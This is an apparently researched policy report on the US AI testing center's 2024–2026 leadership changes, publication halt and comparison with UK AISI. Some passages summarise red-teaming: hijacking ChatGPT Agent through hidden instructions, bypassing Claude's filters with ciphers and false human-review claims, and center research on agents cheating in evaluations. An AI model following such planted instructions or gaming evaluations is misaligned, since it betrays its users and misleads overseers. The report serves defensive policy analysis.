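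The best evidence that the center could still do difficult work is that it tested the security of OpenAI and Anthropic systems with UK AISI in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reported that both companies had improved their security as a result, but the details are in the companies' own posts.

According to OpenAI's post, the American testers examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. They found two security flaws and combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. An attacker could have used the combination to control the computer the agent was working on and impersonate the user on websites they had logged into. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

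Anthropic's post described how government testers got past the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with especially dangerous requests. Their methods included disguising harmful text with ciphers and falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed it. Anthropic fixed specific weaknesses and redesigned part of its safeguards.

A team that had lost its skilled testers would have struggled to find these flaws, especially in systems that the developers had already tested. But the detailed accounts come from two companies that wanted to show they were cooperating with the government. Outsiders can't learn from these accounts whether the testers found other problems that the companies didn't fix.

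The center's work on agent hijacking also began before Kelly left and continued after the change of administration. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent follows them instead of its user. The center's staff published experiments on it in January 2025. They built an imitation of Google's office software and filled it with thousands of realistic files generated by language models. By March 2026 they had added an automated system that tries many attacks, keeps those that work best and varies them to find stronger ones. The system measures how much effort an attacker needs to break each model.

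NIST reported that ordinary security benchmarks often make models look safer than they are against attackers who adapt, and that Chinese models were much more vulnerable than leading American ones. The center's staff also published research on how agents cheat in evaluations, drafted guidelines for automated testing, and received about 400 responses to a public request for advice on agent security.

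#### The Chinese models

The center's September 2025 report compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American models. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, that model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models.

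These results suited the administration's policy, so it is fair to ask whether they were biased. Other researchers can run similar tests because anyone can download DeepSeek's models. They can't do this with an American company's unreleased model, so the public depends much more on what the center reports.

#### Forty evaluations completed, not published

In its May 2026 announcement of new testing agreements, NIST described the center's more than 40 evaluations as completed, though some accounts describe them as published. NIST's wording fits the memoranda, which let developers and testers keep results confidential, and the small number of public reports. In its March 2026 overview of the center's testing, NIST listed only two publications about Chinese models, both on DeepSeek.

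The total therefore shows that the center was busy, but outsiders can't judge the quality of most of those evaluations. Some of the center's tests were only automated checks of general abilities such as mathematics. There is also no comparable total for Kelly's year, so the figure doesn't show whether testing sped up or slowed down.

### How much staff continuity explains

Christiano's presence probably helped keep the testing going. The hijacking work is better evidence of institutional memory than the total number of evaluations, because the later system built on methods the center had developed under the previous administration. The joint tests with UK AISI also continued an existing partnership. Some people who knew the methods and the British testers must have stayed, or passed on what they knew before they left.

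But the center's capacity has always depended partly on people outside its staff. It has government experts on its TRAINS taskforce and research agreements with METR, the RAND Corporation, SecureBio and several universities, some of which give it access to private tests and data. If the center's biology specialist left, for example, a colleague could still consult government biologists and use an outside group's questions, but someone would have to know how to turn those questions into a sound evaluation of a model.

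Political demand mattered as well. Lutnick kept the center when he could have closed it, and the Action Plan gave it work the administration wanted done. Developers had reason to cooperate because free expert attacks on their products helped them find flaws before criminals did. Experienced staff could not have continued this work if the administration had closed the center or the companies had withdrawn access.

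Nor did their presence prevent the later halt to publication that ABC News reported.

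## Collin Burns and Chris Fall: two directors within three months of 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to fill the vacancy at the US center. Burns left within days, and his replacement, the science administrator Chris Fall, resigned on 20 July. The center has had only an acting director since.

### Two accounts of Burns's removal

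Burns had been on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk, which cited his LinkedIn profile. Elizabeth Kelly, the only previous director, had come from the White House, so Burns would have been the first to come from a company whose models the center tested.

The better-known account of Burns's removal comes from The Washington Post's sources. According to MeriTalk's summary, the Post reported on 24 April that the administration had asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) later noted that he had been in the job for four days.

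The Commerce Department's version came out a day before the Post's article. Sources told The Daily Signal that the department had picked Burns, then chose Fall while Burns was still being onboarded. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

The disagreement over whether Burns had started work may be only about wording. New employees spend their first days on paperwork and training, so he could have been four days into the job and still in onboarding. The department's account of who made the decision doesn't mention the White House, but it doesn't rule out White House involvement. If the president's staff told Commerce to find someone else, Commerce could still truthfully say that it had selected Fall.

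The reason for Burns's departure is harder to establish. The claim about Anthropic rests on the Post's sources, and much of the later coverage repeats it. Axios wrote that Burns was "reportedly pushed out". Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "many believe" hostility to Anthropic was the cause, and cited the Post. An Associated Press story on ABC News reported as fact that the center's director was hired and fired within days, but gave no motive.

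Still, the department offered no other explanation. Its spokesman praised Fall's "scientific leadership", but employers rarely replace someone in his first week because they have found a better candidate. It is also odd that the White House had to "realise" where Burns came from, since his public profile named his employer. Commerce probably hired him knowing his background, and the White House objected when it found out. This is an inference from the timing and the department's silence, and the department's records could prove it wrong.

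The dispute behind the reported objection had begun earlier in 2026, when talks over the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's models in classified settings broke down, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Anthropic would not allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, then declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and the two sides went to court. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser until March, had also attacked the company for hiring Biden's staff.

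Burns had no known part in any of this, and not all of the government shunned Anthropic. In the week of his removal, The Daily Signal cited a report that the National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities that was available to only about 40 organisations.

### What recusal and selling shares can fix

Federal law addresses conflicts of interest for officials who come from a company. A criminal statute bars them from taking part in matters that directly affect their own finances, so a director who owns shares in a developer must sell them or stay out of those matters. Under ethics rules, even officials with no financial stake should stay out of matters in which a former employer is a party for a year after leaving it, if a reasonable person would question their impartiality. Their agency can make an exception if it decides that the government's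 need for them outweighs the concern.

Selling shares reduces the number of matters a director has to avoid. A new director who still owned shares in Anthropic might have to let others draft a guideline on testing frontier models, because it could raise costs for the few companies that build them. After a sale, the director could work on the guideline and would mainly have to avoid matters that involve Anthropic directly, such as a test of Claude or a change to the company's testing agreement. A deputy could handle those for a year.

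Burns's time at OpenAI would have been easier to deal with because the one-year period for OpenAI had presumably run out. He had joined Anthropic about sixteen months before Commerce chose him.

These remedies work less well in an industry with so few companies. By May 2026 the center had agreements with five rival developers. If its testers found a serious flaw in an OpenAI model, the finding could help Anthropic win customers. A director who had sold every share would gain nothing from that and could lawfully approve the finding, but OpenAI might still wonder whether the center had tested its model more harshly than its rivals' models. The director could address this concern by stepping back from all tests of frontier models, as Paul Christiano did on joining the OpenAI Foundation's board, but that would remove most of the director's work.

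Neither remedy changes what a person believes. A researcher may leave Anthropic with no shares and no plan to return, yet still agree with the company about which risks are serious and what governments should do about them. Some conservatives were worried about this. Days before Burns's removal, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Jason Matheny, a technology adviser in Biden's White House, had used a little-known law to hire staff who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny and the staff had ties to a nonprofit that a major Anthropic investor funded. Critics called this a conflict of interest, but their complaint was about shared views and connections, which selling shares would not remove.

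A shared outlook is also a poor reason to disqualify someone, because everyone who knows enough to run the center has views about AI risk. The usual safeguard is to fix the methods in advance and let outsiders read the results, so that they can check the work.

Finally, recusing Burns could not have met the objection that the Post's sources described. If the White House did not want a former Anthropic employee in charge while it was fighting the company, the problem was political loyalty or the appearance of it, and conflict-of-interest rules don't address either.

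### What excluding company researchers costs

There is a reasonable case for keeping company researchers out of the director's job. The center is small, so it can't easily keep its director out of work involving a particular developer. The director also represents the center to Congress and the public, who may not read the director's ethics agreement. And someone who has never trained a model can do the job. Kelly, for example, came from economic policy and left the technical programmes to others.

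The same rule would do much more damage if it covered the testers, whose skills are hard to learn outside the companies. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes the center's technical talent as widely thought to be among the strongest in Washington. Its main example is Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, who would have been excluded in 2024 by a ban on people from frontier developers.

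The administration had no such general rule. It kept Christiano, who came from OpenAI, while it reportedly rejected Burns over his ties to Anthropic. Excluding one company's people is worse than excluding every company's, at least for a body that is supposed to measure all companies alike. If the center's staff had inside knowledge of OpenAI's and Google's systems but not Anthropic's, they would probably test Anthropic's models less well, and Anthropic would have reason to doubt that the center treated it fairly.

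The removal may also discourage other candidates, though nobody can count those who decide not to apply. A researcher who joins the government gives up a much larger salary and often company shares, and may find it awkward to return. After Burns's case, they must also consider the risk of losing the new job in the first week because of a dispute between their former employer and the White House. That risk is greatest today for people at Anthropic, but researchers elsewhere can't be sure that their company will stay in favour.

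The removal seems to have done little damage to relations with Anthropic. Less than two weeks later, a spokesperson told Axios that the center's partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated agreements. The center mainly lost a director who could have questioned its testers' methods in detail.

### Fall's three months

Fall had spent years managing government science. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that he became acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research and moved to the Energy Department in 2018. He was acting head of ARPA-E, which funds risky energy research, and then ran the Office of Science until 2021. He also worked on national security in the White House science office. He later became vice president for applied sciences at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research for the government, and was advising the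 deputy commerce secretary when the Commerce Department chose him to lead the center.

Fall therefore knew how to run a laboratory, get a budget and work with the security agencies that advise the center. None of the jobs Bennet lists was at an AI developer, so he would not have had to recuse himself from work involving a former employer. He had less first-hand knowledge of frontier models than Burns, and would have depended more on Christiano and the other testers.

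The center announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, twelve days after The Daily Signal reported Fall's selection. Most of the negotiating must have happened before he arrived. Later that month the center removed details of the agreements from its website, as Quartz (2026) reported, and gave no public explanation.

The center's staff kept testing models as its directors changed. In April, when the center went from having no director to having Burns and then Fall, they evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to NIST. They also assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in mid-June. In July, the month Fall resigned, they published the joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI. All three models have publicly available weights, so testing them did not require a director to persuade a company to share an unreleased model.

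#### The dispute over Mythos and Fable

In June, while Fall was director, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable, because of concern about their hacking abilities. Anthropic took the models offline, and the department lifted the controls about two weeks later.

The center's work should inform decisions like this one. Transformer reported that the center appeared to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that Fall had been briefed on the model's technical abilities. He then held technical meetings with Anthropic and other officials. But according to Transformer, the evaluations seem to have had little effect on the outcome, which came out of a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick.

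Johnson gives a more favourable picture in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*, writing that the White House had elevated the center's work as a key means of deciding which models were a real advance in cyber and other abilities. Both descriptions could be accurate, because no law obliges officials to follow the center's results. They may want its measurements and still decide on other grounds.

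Anthropic said the center's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong", The Daily Signal reported. That summary may be fair, but Anthropic wanted the controls lifted, and outsiders could not check the summary against the center's own assessments because the administration stopped the center from publishing them that same month.

Transformer also compared the documents that developers publish with new models. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the American center. This is a worrying sign about the center's testing capacity, although the companies choose what to include and the center may have reported flaws in confidence. Blaming Fall for the difference would be unfair, because UK AISI had more than three times the center's staff and almost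 six times its funding, even after a federal technology fund lent the center $10 million over two years on top of its yearly $10 million.

### The resignation

The Commerce Department confirmed on 20 July that Fall was resigning, 88 days after The Daily Signal reported his selection. The department gave no reason, and a spokesperson for the president declined to comment, according to Quartz. Axios, Quartz and CyberScoop did not report a new job for him, at an AI company or anywhere else.

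A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, had spent several weeks reviewing candidates. But in April the department had announced Fall as the center's "next Director" without saying the appointment was temporary. The official's account could still be true, because a department that had just lost one director within days had good reason not to present the next as temporary. Raman had been in office for only twenty days when Fall resigned, so his search must have begun almost as soon as he arrived. This suggests someone had planned to replace Fall before the resignation became public. It is unclear whether Fall had agreed to a short stay from the start or learned in June that he would have to go.

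Khanna made a stronger allegation in one of his letter's questions to Lutnick, writing that public reporting indicated that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall. Earlier in the letter, he wrote that Fall had resigned. One of the articles he cited, from Transformer, appeared while Fall was still in charge, so it can't support the claim about him. Fall left a month after the dispute over Anthropic's models and the halt to publication, but the timing alone is not evidence that either drove him out.

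### An acting director and a changing White House

Raman became the center's acting director when Fall left. He was dean of engineering at Purdue University before he took over NIST, according to NIST (2026). Unlike Craig Burkhardt during the first vacancy, Raman has a title at the center, so it is clear who is responsible. But he also runs the rest of NIST, so the center gets only part of his time.

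In July the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. The center still had none on 8 November, according to ABC News, and no appointment had become public by early December.

The center's staff have kept producing guidance under Raman. In the autumn they released practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft on uplift studies. Recruitment looks worse. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed six teams on 30 September, including cyber, chemistry and biology, and agent security, and none was hiring. The cause may be the budget rather than the missing director, but ABC News reported that the center had also had departures, and it will gradually lose testing capacity if it doesn't replace the people who leave.

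The officials above the center changed too. Sacks left his White House job in March for the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, an outside panel. Sriram Krishnan, who had shaped the administration's AI agenda with him, planned to leave by the end of June, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. The head of policy for Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, also planned to leave, though Axios gave no date. In October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as his new AI czar (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*).

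These exits made a director's job harder. Someone who took over the center in April had to learn which officials mattered for AI policy, and by July several of them had left. Reuters reported that around April, Lutnick had also invited Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to help manage the center, so authority over it was shifting when Fall started.

#### How long the center has had a permanent director

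The table covers the period from Kelly's appointment on 7 February 2024 to 5 December 2026.

| Period | Head of the center | Length |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to February 2025 | Elizabeth Kelly, director | 12 months |
| February 2025 to April 2026 | No director; NIST's acting head oversaw the center | About 14 months |
| April 2026 | Collin Burns, director | 4 days |
| April to July 2026 | Chris Fall, director | About 3 months |
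| Since July 2026 | Arvind Raman, acting director | About 4½ months |

The center has therefore had a permanent director for about 15 of its 34 months (44 per cent), and for about 3 of the 22 months since Kelly left (14 per cent). If the Commerce official was right that Fall's appointment was always temporary, only Burns's four days count towards the second figure.

These percentages are a poor guide to the testing, which continued for over a year without a director. Testers can evaluate a downloadable Chinese model on their own. A vacancy probably does more harm when the center needs someone senior to defend its budget, object to a ban on publishing or insist that officials read a finding before they act on it. Fall's experience in June suggests that even a permanent director may not succeed at this, at least after only two months in the job and with no legal power over the decision.

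## Unpublished test results and the move of US testing officials toward the White House

On 2 June 2026, about six weeks after the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall to lead the US center, President Trump signed an executive order that put other agencies in charge of the government's most sensitive AI tests. A week later, the press reported that administration officials had told the center to stop publishing its evaluations. By October the White House was planning to take over some of the center's senior staff.

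### The June order

The part of the order on testing (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) is about hacking. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, had to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross it.

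The same agencies had to design a voluntary scheme for developers. A company can ask whether a model it is developing is covered. If so, the company can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order creates no licensing requirement.

Trump had rejected an earlier draft that allowed 90 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an analysis by a law and policy institute critical of the administration. At the pace UK AISI planned in 2024, 30 days would be enough for automated tests and some manual work, but would leave little time for full red teaming if that initial work turned up something serious.

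The order does not name the US center. The three agencies must consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, while they design the tests and the voluntary scheme, but the NSA's director does not have to consult Commerce about which models are covered. The center kept its own agreements with developers and its work on biology and chemistry. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes the center as the lead for unclassified evaluations, including cyber ones, but the center no longer leads the cyber tests that are most likely to affect a release.

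The agencies that took over those tests have also lost staff and leaders. The Brennan Center reported that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, and that the agency had lacked a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office. The NSA's leadership was purged in 2025. The Treasury knows banking security but has little expertise in AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the order relies on existing funds and does not specify who should do technical work such as building the tests. Giving the NSA a leading role was still reasonable, because it has far more experience of cyberattacks than a small standards center.

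### The instruction to stop publishing

The Wall Street Journal reported the halt on 9 June, citing unnamed sources. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the Journal's story, officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), an entry on a website that logs federal actions it objects to, also cites the Journal and names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials. The text of the instruction does not seem to be public, so its exact scope is unclear.

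The June order did not require the halt. It makes the new cyber testing classified and lets the agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it does not mention the center's unclassified evaluations. The officials may still have had a sensible reason to pause, since the center might have published a score before the agencies decided which cyber results to classify, and they might later have wanted to keep it secret. That reason became weaker in August, when the White House finished the voluntary framework.

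Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Budd (2026) asked them to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's new role and argued that the agency and the center could work together. His main concern was competition. He wrote that open findings help American researchers, and that the center's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

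Budd also read the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The wording is ambiguous and may let the director decide only which models are covered. If Budd is right, an intelligence agency controls even the limited sharing of results that the order allows.

In his August letter to Lutnick, Khanna asked why publishing had been blocked and whether the center would keep testing Chinese models for propaganda. The AI Action Plan had told the center to publish the results of such tests "as appropriate", but Khanna cited a report that its latest evaluations did not cover propaganda. He asked for answers by 1 September.

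Neither letter seems to have received a public answer. In November the White House did not respond to specific questions about the center from the Associated Press, whose story appeared on ABC News.

### What the center has published since June

The center kept publishing some research after the reported halt, so the Associated Press's statement that it had stopped is too broad. NIST lists three later assessments of Chinese models. The first, on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, appeared on 17 July, less than six weeks after the Journal's story. A joint report with UK AISI on Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed six days later, and an assessment of GLM-5.3 came out after that model's release in August. The center's staff also kept writing guidance. Most recently, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on 24 November that is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

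The assessments appear to credit Chinese products as well as criticize them. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) calls the model probably the most capable that anyone could download when it came out, and rates its cyber abilities as similar to those of Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 also seemed harder to hijack than the other Chinese models of its kind that CAISI had tested, though it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. The key findings do not mention Chinese government narratives, which fits Khanna's complaint.

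NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also includes some results for American models. One test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, a working attack that lets the attacker run any code on the target, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

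The report's text does not name those American models, and the testers had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The report therefore shows that some American models are much better at hacking than Kimi K3, but not which company made them or how well the safeguards work.

Public reports on American models were already rare before June. NIST's list includes no evaluation devoted to an American model since the joint British and American tests of late 2024. The Congressional Research Service notes that the center's original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. The halt therefore ended less public reporting than the headlines suggested.

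The larger loss may be the reports that the center could have written with its new access. It had announced agreements with three more developers only a month earlier. Fall said then that the agreements would help expand the center's work "in the public interest", Axios reported.

### Who controls the center now

The center is still formally part of NIST, but around April, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage it jointly with his department, according to a senior Commerce official cited by The Information and relayed by Reuters. This could explain why a White House cyber official told a Commerce Department center what it could publish.

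In October Reuters relayed another plan, which would move three senior officials from the center to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with Commerce had shown that the center's leadership needed to be closer to where the White House makes AI decisions. The report did not name the three.

On 8 November, the Associated Press reported a looser arrangement, in which, according to two former officials, the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. The two stories may describe the same plan at different stages. Both rely on anonymous sources, and it is unclear whether the three officials have moved.

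An informal arrangement makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. If the center finishes a report and it is never published, the decision could have come from NIST's director Arvind Raman, from Lutnick, or from either of the White House officials. Congress would have trouble finding out who made it, because no public document sets out who can change a test plan or hold back a finding.

Jay Clayton, Trump's AI czar since October, leads the new Super Intelligence Force, Duster reported. Its job is to coordinate federal AI policy and the government's dealings with industry and public groups, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*. Clayton has no known direct authority over the center.

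The table shows who had a say in federal AI testing by late 2026.

| Official or agency | Role |
|---|---|
| Treasury, NSA and CISA | Develop classified cyber tests and the voluntary scheme for developers |
| The NSA's director | Decides which models are covered |
| Howard Lutnick and Arvind Raman | Formally responsible for the center |
| Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross | Reportedly help to manage the center from the White House |
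| Jay Clayton | Coordinates AI policy across the government |

### The third name

The center's latest name comes from a separate order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which Trump signed on 29 September. The order made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). *AI by any other name* (Dickey) notes that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged.

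NIST adopted the term quickly. It last changed its general AI page, now called *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after Trump signed the order. The center's name changed from CAISI to CAISSI.

The June 2025 renaming came with a new mission, but the latest renaming seems to have changed only the wording, and the center's stated tasks are much the same as before. The new name may still mislead people, because "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, while the center tests models that already exist. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported on 6 December that some federal agencies still say "AI". The center's publications now appear under three names, which makes its record harder for outsiders to follow.

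### Independence, influence and money

Observers disagree about whether the center should be closer to the White House. Critics told the Associated Press that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would do such work. Others argued that the move could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

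The evidence so far supports the critics more. If The Standing's account is right, the best-known decision by one of the center's White House managers was to stop the center's reports. However, there is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding.

Officials could exaggerate a bad test result to punish a company they dislike as easily as they could bury one to protect a company they favor. The administration has treated Anthropic harshly, and a federal judge found its decision to label the company a supply chain risk unconstitutional, according to the Brennan Center. The Brennan Center also notes that some developers have made large donations to Trump or his projects while lobbying for exemptions from regulation. Even an honestly reported result may look suspicious if it comes from an office close to the president.

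The June dispute over Anthropic's models is the strongest case for more influence, because the center's evaluations seem to have had little effect on the president's advisers. The advisers might have listened more to testers they worked with every day. But that influence doesn't require secrecy, since the center's staff could brief the White House before a decision and publish an unclassified summary afterwards.

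The June order brought no new funding, and none of the center's teams was hiring at the end of September. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget according to the Associated Press. That would put the British budget at about $80 million. The loan from the federal technology fund raises the center's total to about $15 million a year, still less than a fifth of the British figure.

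The government could afford to give the center more. The White House's latest budget proposal would cut CISA by $700 million, which is 70 times the center's annual funding. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. A much larger request for the center in the next budget would be the first good evidence that its closeness to the White House helps it.

### Testing without public results

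The center could maintain its testing capacity even though it has stopped publishing results. Companies can still submit models, and some may be more open with testers if they know that rivals won't read about their models' flaws. Access to the NSA's knowledge could improve the cyber tests. Staffing is the greater risk to capacity. If three senior people leave a small center for the White House, its testers lose experienced managers. Researchers who want to publish their work may also prefer to go elsewhere.

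The center's credibility suffers sooner. Suppose its testers find that a new American model can break into a bank's network, and the developer says a week later that it has fixed its safeguards. If the center published a report, the bank's security staff could see what the testers tried, and academics could question the method. Without one, outsiders have to rely on the company's summary, as they did in June when Anthropic described the center's view of its safeguards.

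Testers have good reasons to keep the details of an attack secret, as UK AISI also does. But the Kimi K3 report shows that they can publish scores and describe their methods without giving criminals instructions. UK AISI also publishes reports on American models, but these depend on its access to the models, which the White House interrupted in September.

### How much leadership turnover contributed

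Policy explains most of these changes. The center had a permanent director when the halt came, a week after the June order, so a vacancy can't have caused it. Fall either could not prevent it or did not try. The latest name came from an order that applied to the whole executive branch.

Turnover may have contributed more to the White House's role in managing the center. Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross at about the same time that Collin Burns was appointed and removed. A department with an established director would have had less need for two outside managers. Since July, the center has had only a part-time head, Raman, who has less time to defend its independence. But the White House cited coordination as its reason. Whoever was director, the president's staff would probably have wanted more control over testing as AI became a matter of national security.

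Delays in publishing also began long before the halt. A former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department wrote in Just Security, a law and policy journal, that the center tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025. The results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders were indecisive. Most of that delay must have come after Elizabeth Kelly left, when the center had no director to press for publication.

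The lack of a director doesn't fully explain even that case. The Kimi K3 report came out a week after the model's release and three days after Fall resigned, when the center again had no permanent director. The difference was probably that higher-ranking officials wanted the Kimi results published.

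## Changes of leadership at the UK AI Security Institute, 2024 to 2026

UK AISI has had three directors since its launch in November 2023, and its two most senior technical leaders announced in 2026 that they would step down. Its staff have worked under three prime ministers from two parties. The US center went through slightly more change, but the turnover at UK AISI did less visible harm. The institute seems to have had a full-time head throughout, and its staff kept publishing test results.

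| Person | Role at the institute | Came from | Next job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Co-founder | Technology department | Unclear (left in August 2024) |
| Oliver Ilott | Founding director | Civil service | Senior AI posts in the civil service |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director | GCHQ | GCHQ |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | OpenAI | Part-time vice-chair of the institute, government adviser and Stanford fellow |
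| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist | Google DeepMind | New research nonprofit, with an advisory role at the institute |
| Henry de Zoete | Director since August 2026 | Government AI adviser | Still in post |
| Nate Burnikell | Chief strategy officer since August 2026 | The institute's research unit | Still in post |

None of these people left for an AI company, with the possible exception of Rajkumar, whose next job is unclear. Leung and Irving had moved from AI companies into government.

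### The 2024 election

Rajkumar had spent two years as a policy adviser in the technology department and its predecessor. He helped create the institute, the Bletchley summit and the AI Research Resource, which provides public computing for AI research. In August 2024 he announced on X that he had left the civil service, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*. Labour had won the general election the month before, but he gave no political reason for leaving and wrote that he would keep working on "advancing global progress in AI".

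The new government kept the institute and let it keep hiring. DSIT's *Appointments by exception since 4 July 2024* lists three officials whom the department appointed in August 2024 without the usual open competition. The department called this a typical number and said that many of its recent hires without open competition were technical staff for the institute.

Labour had bigger plans for the institute but has not carried them out so far. Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, was preparing an AI bill that would have turned it into an arm's-length body, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. This would have given its testers some independence from ministers. When a peer asked in October 2025 whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd answered for the government that existing regulators should oversee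 most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute*. A year later the institute was still part of a department and still had no power to demand a model.

### The new name and the narrower remit

Kyle announced the change from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He launched a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which he left to other programmes in his department.

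Critics disliked the change for different reasons. The technology site The Register joked that people could now enjoy biased, racist AI as long as they didn't use it for terrorism or sex crimes (quoted in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*). eWeek's reporter saw the new name as part of a friendlier approach to business under Prime Minister Keir Starmer.

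Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, was more worried about the AI Security Institute's work with the defence ministry. She warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could clear AI systems for military use before they were ready. She wanted evaluations "insulated from industry partnerships".

Kyle's letter shows that the remit narrowed on bias, but it narrowed much less elsewhere. The government had put "both AI safety and security" in scope at the launch, according to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, and Kyle still wanted research on dangers from the models themselves as well as from criminals who misuse them. In 2026 the AI Security Institute still listed alignment (whether AI systems behave as intended), human influence and the resilience of society among its research areas. Its staff had also published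 a study in the journal *Science*, with more than 76,000 participants, on how AI persuades people. The new British remit did not include promoting the country's AI industry, whereas the US center's did after it too was renamed four months later.

Khlaaf's point about partnerships is harder to answer. In *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), the interim director listed a new research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data and joint publications. He also mentioned wider agreements between the British government and Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that commit the companies to working with the institute. Such agreements help testers get access to models. They also give ministers who want a company's investment a reason to fear a harsh report about it, although there is no public evidence that ministers have softened one.

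### Ilott, Beaumont and Leung in 2025

Ilott left the director's job when he was promoted to interim director general for AI at DSIT, the department that housed the institute, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that he moved in August 2026 to lead an AI Taskforce in the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet. He was no longer involved in the institute's daily work, but he brought first-hand knowledge of testing to the group of officials who advise ministers on AI.

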